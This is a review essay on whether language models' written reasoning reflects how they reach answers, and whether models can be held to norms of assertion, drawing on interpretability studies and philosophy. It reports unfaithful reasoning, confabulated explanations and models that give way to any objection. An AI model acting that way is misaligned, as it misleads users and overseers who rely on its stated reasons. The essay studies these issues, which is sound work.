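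| Type of problem | After a wrong number (%) | After a wrong statement in words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **School mathematics** | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| **Harder reasoning** | 64.5 (arithmetic with several steps) | 40.9 (average over many tasks) |

The difficulty of the problem mattered much more than the kind of mistake. The pattern was similar for a Llama model but weaker for a small DeepSeek model trained to reason, which recovered from more of the mistakes.

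A model that recovers from a mistake in its written reasoning may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as an accountant reading her notes carefully corrects a wrong figure. Jia and Mu tried to separate such corrections from cases in which the model carried on as if the mistake were not there. When a language model sorted the cases, the share it classed as carrying on ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on its instructions.

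Results from larger models also suggest that difficulty matters. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the full DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mainly required recalling facts, a probe could often read the final answer from the network's state near the start of the reasoning, long before the text indicated it. Making the model answer early gave similar results. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable more gradually, and for DeepSeek-R1 it did so at almost the same rate in the network as in the text.

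*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not find the early answers in a much smaller DeepSeek model. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its probe was right 29.4 percent of the time, hardly better than the 26.7 percent from always guessing the most common answer. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that answers become readable later in smaller models, which may encode fewer of them at the start.

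Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. On mathematics problems, this changed GPT-5.4's answers 8.8 percent of the time and Claude's 4.8 percent. They call reasoning decorative when deleting a sentence rarely changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. But Kimi-K2.5 clearly needed to write out steps, since it solved 2 percent of the mathematics problems without them and 96 percent with them, even though deleting any one step changed its answer only 1.4 percent of the time. Perhaps the other sentences contained enough to make up for the missing one.

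The high scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer 88 percent of the time when judging whether a film review was positive or negative. But when the researchers gave it only one of its steps, it recovered its original answer just 1.6 percent of the time. Guessing would have recovered it about half the time, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

The answer seems to depend more on the stated reasons when a model can't solve the problem without writing, but deleting single sentences is a poor way to measure this dependence. A model can also need to write without needing the stated reasons, since the maze models needed to write but did just as well with irrelevant searches.

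### People who explain choices they did not make

People's explanations are unreliable too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. Sometimes they don't know that something influenced them, or even that they encountered it. Psychologists use the term "confabulation" for people's sincere but false explanations of their own judgements.

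In experiments on choice blindness, a participant chooses one of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly hands over the other. Many participants don't notice and go on to explain why they chose the face they are now holding. Johansson (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found very few differences in the language.

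Models produce similar inventions. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a prompt falsely connected The Hague with Douglas County. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the connection and wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska. No such village exists, so the model can't have learned this about Nebraska.

These results don't show that people never know their reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) mentions an early objection to Nisbett and Wilson, that an effect measured across a group cannot establish what any one person knew about herself. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people who think aloud report what they are attending to at the time, rather than constructing an explanation later. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons*, adds that people often correctly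 report what they acted on without knowing why it mattered to them. A woman may know that she chose a flat for its light without knowing that she cares about light because she grew up in a basement.

A model's explanations can be informative without being complete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could better predict a model's answers when shown its explanations of earlier answers. With the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them.

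An answer may still have rested on reasons even if the explanation given for it is completely false. A doctor may recognise measles from a rash and later tell a student that she diagnosed it from the fever. Her explanation is wrong, but the rash was a good reason for the diagnosis. Similarly, if Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" and then generated the explanation that it had remembered a map, the swaps would still show that its answer depended on an internal state for Texas.

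The same applies to some of the hints. If an expert says that the answer is B, that is a reason to answer B, and people constantly rely on reasons like this. A model that changes its answer to B and then writes only about chemistry gives a misleading account of a step that may have been reasonable. To show that an answer rested on no reasons, a researcher would have to change everything that bears on the question and find that the answer stays the same. The copper reply would be such an answer if the model still wrote "conducts" after the user changed the sample's colour and density to those of sulphur.

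## A chatbot that withdraws a claim: whether a model can be bound by norms

When people give reasons, others can hold them to what they said. If a chemist says that a sample conducts because it is copper, and a colleague shows that it is sulphur, the chemist has to defend the claim or take it back. Even if a model's answers depended on its stated reasons in the right way, it would still be unclear whether the model owes it to anyone to withdraw an answer when those reasons fail.

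In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) looked for this kind of answerability in a short exchange with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Muhammad first asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, read the reply as a set of commitments in Brandom's sense, and then challenged those commitments in two ways.

The second prompt asked the model to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". New words can bring new commitments, as in Brandom's example of "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans that committed its users to inferring that a German was cruel. The third prompt asked the model to suppose that long-term studies show that AI companions make people more withdrawn and harm their mental health, and asked whether this conflicted with the first answer.

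| Commitment in the first answer | After the new vocabulary | After the conflicting studies |
|---|---|---|
| Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships | Kept | Weakened, since the studies would cast doubt on whether users make informed choices |
| AI companions can give genuine comfort | Kept | Never withdrawn, though the model agreed that the studies would contradict it |
| They carry risks, such as dependency | Put more strongly | Put more strongly, but as a hypothesis |
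| Governments should regulate them, not ban them | Kept, with stricter regulation | Softened, so that severe and widespread harm might justify a ban |

Muhammad concludes that the model described how a reasonable speaker would revise these commitments but did not fully revise them itself. It used phrases such as "if the data showed" and never wrote that its claim about comfort was false. In the second answer, it accepted that companies might exploit lonely people but did not reconsider whether those people were choosing freely.

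The model may have been right not to withdraw the claim about comfort. Whisky comforts people and can also make them withdrawn and depressed, so evidence of long-term harm doesn't show that the comfort was never genuine. Hearing a made-up finding also doesn't tell a speaker that it is true, so "if the data showed" is a reasonable reply. Muhammad objects that this caution let the model describe a defeat of its claim without ever accepting one. A real finding that plainly contradicted an earlier claim would have been a fairer test.

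One dialogue proves little, because chatbots usually choose at random among probable tokens and another run might have produced a clean withdrawal. Muhammad, who concedes that the test is narrow, did not give the same prompts to people. The test also stopped too early to show whether a withdrawal is more than a polite phrase. A further prompt could ask the model for a leaflet for lonely pensioners, to see whether it still recommended AI companions.

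People also hedge and forget what they said. Muhammad replies that others can remind a person of what she said and make her correct it, whereas Claude's answers form a single speaker's record only because readers treat them as one. But if that is the difference, the result of the test hardly matters, because readers would still have been keeping the record even if Claude had written "My earlier claim was false".

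### Being wrong, responding to error and answering for it

The test measures how a model responds to a challenge, but Muhammad's conclusion is about whether the model is bound by any norms. A third, much weaker claim is that people can assess a model's outputs by human norms. If a model writes that copper is an insulator, the sentence is wrong in the way that a signpost pointing the wrong way is wrong.

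A model is sensitive to norms if it drops a conclusion when new information undermines it and corrects a mistake when someone points it out. It is responsible if it is obliged to correct its mistakes, whether or not it does. Leighton holds in *Do LLMs Speak?* that current models are sensitive to norms but not responsible. In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Louvre, and explains that she meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and mentions that town's replica of the Eiffel Tower. The correction lets the user carry on planning her trip, but it doesn't show that the model had any obligation to her.

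Few people deny that we can assess outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye must deny that we can assess them as true or false, since a meaningless sentence is neither, but they can agree that an output might mislead a reader. Most of the dispute is about sensitivity and responsibility.

### Conforming to a norm without following it

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends and extends an article that argues against both. Sambrotta presents the article's argument roughly as follows.

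1. Understanding a language requires following norms of inference, not just behaving in line with them.
2. Following these norms requires taking part in a practice in which people treat one another as committed, entitled and open to challenge.
3. Training gives a model only statistical patterns in the use of tokens, even when it includes human feedback.
4. So a model conforms to norms of inference without following them, and does not understand language.

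Step 3, which is about sensitivity, is the weakest part. When researchers replaced Texas with another state, Claude 3.5 Haiku named that state's capital. The phrase "statistical patterns" doesn't distinguish a model that does this from one that has memorised word pairs. At the Zürich conference *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism*, André Freitas, who worked on the circuit for syllogisms, argued that models are quite good at material inference but are not yet formal reasoners.

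However, the argument doesn't need step 3. Someone could accept that models handle defeaters very well and still deny that they take part in the practice described in step 2. Three other speakers at the conference gave reasons for this view.

Bahareh Izadi holds that a participant in giving and asking for reasons must be able to recognise others' authority to hold her to account, be able to undertake commitments, and have a standing in the community. Izadi concludes that models are not participants because they meet none of these conditions. Standing differs from the other conditions because a community can grant it, as when a baby inherits a house before she can understand what a house is. If people began to treat models as participants, models might acquire a standing without changing, but that would not make them able to recognise anyone's authority.

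Reto Gubelmann argues that to take part in a practice governed by norms, one must be able to set goals of one's own and sometimes violate them. A man who lights a cigarette after resolving to quit has violated his own goal, while a smoke alarm that stays silent has only broken down. Software seems unable to set or violate goals of its own, so it might not be able to take part in such a practice. Gubelmann thinks that crediting software with goals would presuppose some kind of dualism between the mental and the physical, and that even the mental side seems unable to have goals.

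One can reply that a model falls short of a goal it set when it writes a plan to check its answer and then doesn't check it. Gubelmann could answer that the goal came from the developers or the user. But people get many of their goals from their parents, so he needs to explain what makes a goal someone's own.

Ulf Hlobil argues that an AI system can genuinely follow norms only if its nature sets a standard of well-being for it. If current models have no such nature, they do not follow norms. He supports this premise with a new reading of Kripke's puzzle about rules, which makes it hard to say why 31 is a mistake for a pupil who is doubling. Looking to a living thing's nature is appealing because it provides a standard that isn't just what usually happens. Drought harms an oak even in a year when most oaks are short of water.

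Hlobil also argues that AI is not subject to punishment, which is supposed to make the offender worse off. This matters if treating a performance as incorrect involves being ready to punish it, as in Brandom's story about the hominids. But courts fine companies and hold them to contracts, although a company has no well-being apart from that of the people involved in it. Health is also very different from arithmetic, and what is good for a pupil doesn't obviously settle whether she was doubling or counting pieces of a disc.

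Monti reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that communicating properly involves reflecting on the norms behind one's conduct and changing course accordingly. A chatbot, Monti argues, only adapts to what its user types. These four arguments are objections to the claim that a model is responsible. They do not show that it will draw bad conclusions or fail to correct them, so even excellent scores on robustness tests would not answer the objections.

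### A reward and a teacher's correction

The case that training puts models under norms rests mainly on human feedback. Pretraining favors accurate prediction of text, even when the text is mistaken. If a pupil's essay has called copper an insulator, the model should predict that the pupil will do so again. Human raters would mark down the same claim in a chatbot's answer because it is false. Feedback therefore holds the model's outputs to a standard other than what people are likely to write.

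In one common method, raters choose between two answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts their choices:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If 80 percent of raters prefer an answer that admits a mistake to one that insists on it, the first answer's score should be higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that it tends to write higher-scoring answers.

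In Sellars's account, parents encourage a child to speak as she ought to before she knows the rule. Similarly, raters know what a model's answers ought to be like, and their choices lead the model to write such answers. However, the two kinds of training differ in several ways.

| | Parent or teacher | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has the standard in mind** | The adult | The raters and the developers who instruct them |
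| **What the correction applies to** | Often a single remark | Often a whole answer |
| **What the learner receives** | Praise or disapproval, and later reasons | A change to its weights |
| **Whether the learner can argue back** | Yes, when she is old enough | Not with the raters |
| **How long it lasts** | All her life | Until training ends |
| **How the corrector sees the learner** | As someone who will have to answer for what she says | Usually as a product to improve |
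| **Whether the learner goes on to correct others** | Yes | Sometimes, when people use it to grade answers |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Parents correct small children long before the children can understand the reasons, and praise presumably works by changing something in the child's brain.

A more important difference is how long a correction lasts. Leighton describes a user who tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The model agrees and apologises, but it may write "Sydney" again in a new conversation. If a pupil accepted the correction every Monday and wrote "Sydney" again every Tuesday, the teacher would not think the pupil had really accepted it.

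Sambrotta emphasises how the corrector sees the learner. Parents who correct a child treat her as having committed herself and as answerable for that commitment, as well as sorting her remarks into good and bad. But this describes the parents' attitude, and raters could take the same attitude towards a model without changing any ratings. If the attitude is enough to create a norm, whether a model is bound by norms depends on how other people regard it. If it is not enough, the child must also contribute something, and critics need to say what.

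Ratings also leave open which standard a model has learned. "Withdraw a claim when the user shows that it is false" and "withdraw a claim when the user objects" require the same answer whenever the user is right. If users were right in 900 of 1,000 training conversations, a model that always gave way would do the right thing 90 percent of the time. Leighton's exchange about Canberra fits both rules. To tell them apart, one could insist that the capital is Sydney after the model has correctly written "Canberra". A model that apologises has learned to give way. One that keeps its answer here, but changes it when the user produces good evidence against it, is much closer to following the norm.

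Other deviant rules would also survive this test, but some would survive any child's upbringing too. The objection that feedback might instil "only a further regularity" therefore applies equally to upbringing. With enough varied ratings, feedback could make a model as sensitive to a norm as upbringing makes a person.

Feedback alone doesn't seem to create responsibility. A keeper can adjust a church clock until it strikes correctly, but nobody thinks the clock is responsible for giving the right time. In Sellars's account, a child moves beyond merely being corrected when she can criticise speech, including her own. Models can be poor at such criticism, as o3-mini was when it graded its own answers in the tests of potemkin understanding.

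### In the game without playing it

People already hold chatbots' outputs to account by asking for sources, complaining about contradictions and rejecting bad arguments. Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to argue that an AI system enters the space of reasons if it plays the game of giving and asking for reasons, and that its network's extreme complexity doesn't prevent this. The point about complexity seems right, since we can ask a friend for her reasons without understanding her brain. But those who deny that models are participants can accept all of this and still say that no current model can play the game.

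*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes that view, holding that models' outputs enter into human practices of assessment but that models do not keep score themselves. Yet a chatbot can appear to keep score. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is a vegetarian and later asks how to roast the chicken she has bought. If the chatbot asks whether she is cooking for someone else, it has responded to the tension between two things she said. In Brandom's theory, a scorekeeper also treats the speaker as owing an explanation. A scorekeeper would ask the same question, but asking it doesn't show whether the chatbot treats her as owing anything.

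The philosopher Peter Wolfendale takes a middle position. Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* that Wolfendale compares the outputs of language models to rumours. A rumour that a bank is about to fail may have no single author, and perhaps nobody ever meant it in quite its present form, but people can still ask whether it is true, where it came from and what to do about it. Wolfendale adds that people also gossip, talk lazily and revise what they have said, so the difference between people and models is not all or nothing. One remaining difference is that others can ask a person for her reasons and change her views through discussion.

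The comparison with a rumour is a good argument that outputs can be assessed without an author who intends them. It is less apt for sensitivity, because a chatbot, unlike a rumour, can reply to a question. When a rumour does damage, we blame the people who spread it.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further and argue that language models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents. They start from observations of what ChatGPT does and rely on the idea that the parts of a mind form a connected network. For instance, one might reason that ChatGPT answers questions, that nobody can answer a question without understanding it, and that understanding requires beliefs. A sceptic will reject the first premise, saying that ChatGPT "answers" questions only as a calculator does. But ChatGPT, unlike a calculator, responds when someone challenges its answer, so the sceptic has to explain why that difference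 doesn't matter.

### Who asserts what a chatbot writes

If a chatbot writes that copper conducts electricity, perhaps somebody other than the chatbot has asserted it. Companies make assertions through their spokespeople, and they could do so through software. If an airline installs a chatbot to answer passengers' questions and it tells a passenger that she can claim a refund after her flight, she can reasonably hold the airline to that answer. But when a student asks a general chatbot about copper, nobody vouches for the reply in this way. The developer has never seen it, and the student doesn't yet know whether it is true. Sambrotta rejects assertion by proxy as a general account because in ordinary conversations the chatbot doesn't speak on behalf of any identifiable person or body.

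Sambrotta describes another account, proposed by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, which treats assertion as a matter of degree and puts chatbots in an intermediate position, like children in the early stages of learning a language. He objects that this presupposes a partial sensitivity to norms of inference, whereas models respond only to norms about which tokens occur together. That objection is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2 doing better than people on the problems about soup and stoves. The comparison with children has a different weakness. Parents treat a two-year-old's "want" as a request partly because she is learning to make requests that she can explain and defend. The model a student consults may have fixed weights, and need not be developing any such ability.

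Fintan Mallory's account, which Sambrotta finds more promising, is that people who talk to chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe. Someone can help a friend find the North Star by telling her to follow the two stars at the end of the Plough's blade. Neither of them believes there is a plough in the sky, but pretending there is one helps them find a real star. In the same way, a user can treat a chatbot's words as if someone had asserted them, and learn something true about copper. A traveller who catches a train because a chatbot gave her the time really does catch it, and on this account she only has to pretend that there was a speaker.

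Sambrotta calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of an assertion although nobody has made the commitment that an assertion involves. They resemble the words of a wedding service recited by someone with no authority to marry anyone. The label fits the answer to the student's question about copper better than the answer to the passenger's question about her refund, because the airline does have a commitment. It may be a mistake to look for one account that covers both.

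### Owing a correction

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that when nobody seems responsible for what a chatbot writes, we must either broaden our notion of responsibility or conclude that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave us without a language for making sense of our dealings with them. It argues for broadening the notion. But the make-believe account makes the second option easier to accept, since people can go on talking about what a chatbot "said" as they talk about the constellation called the Plough.

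Leighton thinks no current model could be responsible, even in a conversation that goes perfectly. A responsible speaker recognises her claims as her own commitments, acknowledges her mistakes as her own, understands what her reasons are for, and bears the consequences of what she says. Giving a chatbot a memory would not be enough, because it could retrieve an earlier claim without recognising it as its own commitment. The system would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, let that reasoning constrain its later claims, and take responsibility for reconciling any conflicts.

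Much of this seems testable. A researcher could give a model access to last month's conversations and see whether it defends, revises or ignores a claim it made there. Leighton writes that the missing responsibility is a conceptual matter, not a shortcoming that better training will overcome, but limits the analysis to current kinds of model. The difference between sensitivity and responsibility may well be conceptual, but which of the two a particular system has would still depend on facts about that system.

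Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test of commitment that doesn't require inferring a model's beliefs from its internal states. He starts from the fact that people can be committed to a norm they break. For example, a driver who believes in speed limits, speeds one evening and reproaches herself is still committed to the limit. A man who never speeds because his car is too old may not be committed to it, so perfect behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for commitment.

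Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it can still do as well as possible at that goal when its own resources change, by switching to a more suitable strategy. For example, a model committed to getting sums right would start writing out the steps if it lost access to a calculator. He also argues that a commitment is stronger the more disruption it survives.

The capacity seems to show that a system is devoted to a goal, but not that it treats the goal as a norm. A burglar whose torch fails may carry on skilfully by touch without thinking that he ought to be burgling the house. Fleig-Goldstein makes a similar point against simpler accounts: someone prone to social media addiction need not think that he ought to use social media. One could extend his test by looking at what the system does after it fails. The driver accepts criticism and tries to do better,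 and a model that did the same for months, across many conversations, would be harder to compare to a church clock.

Lawyers, doctors and teachers already use models' outputs in court filings, clinical records and marking, so institutions can't wait for philosophers to settle whether a model can be bound by norms. Muhammad warns that accepting a model's explanation as a justification can shift responsibility away from the people who should bear it. A hospital that blamed its chatbot for a wrong dose, for example, would be blaming something that, as far as anyone knows, has nothing to lose.
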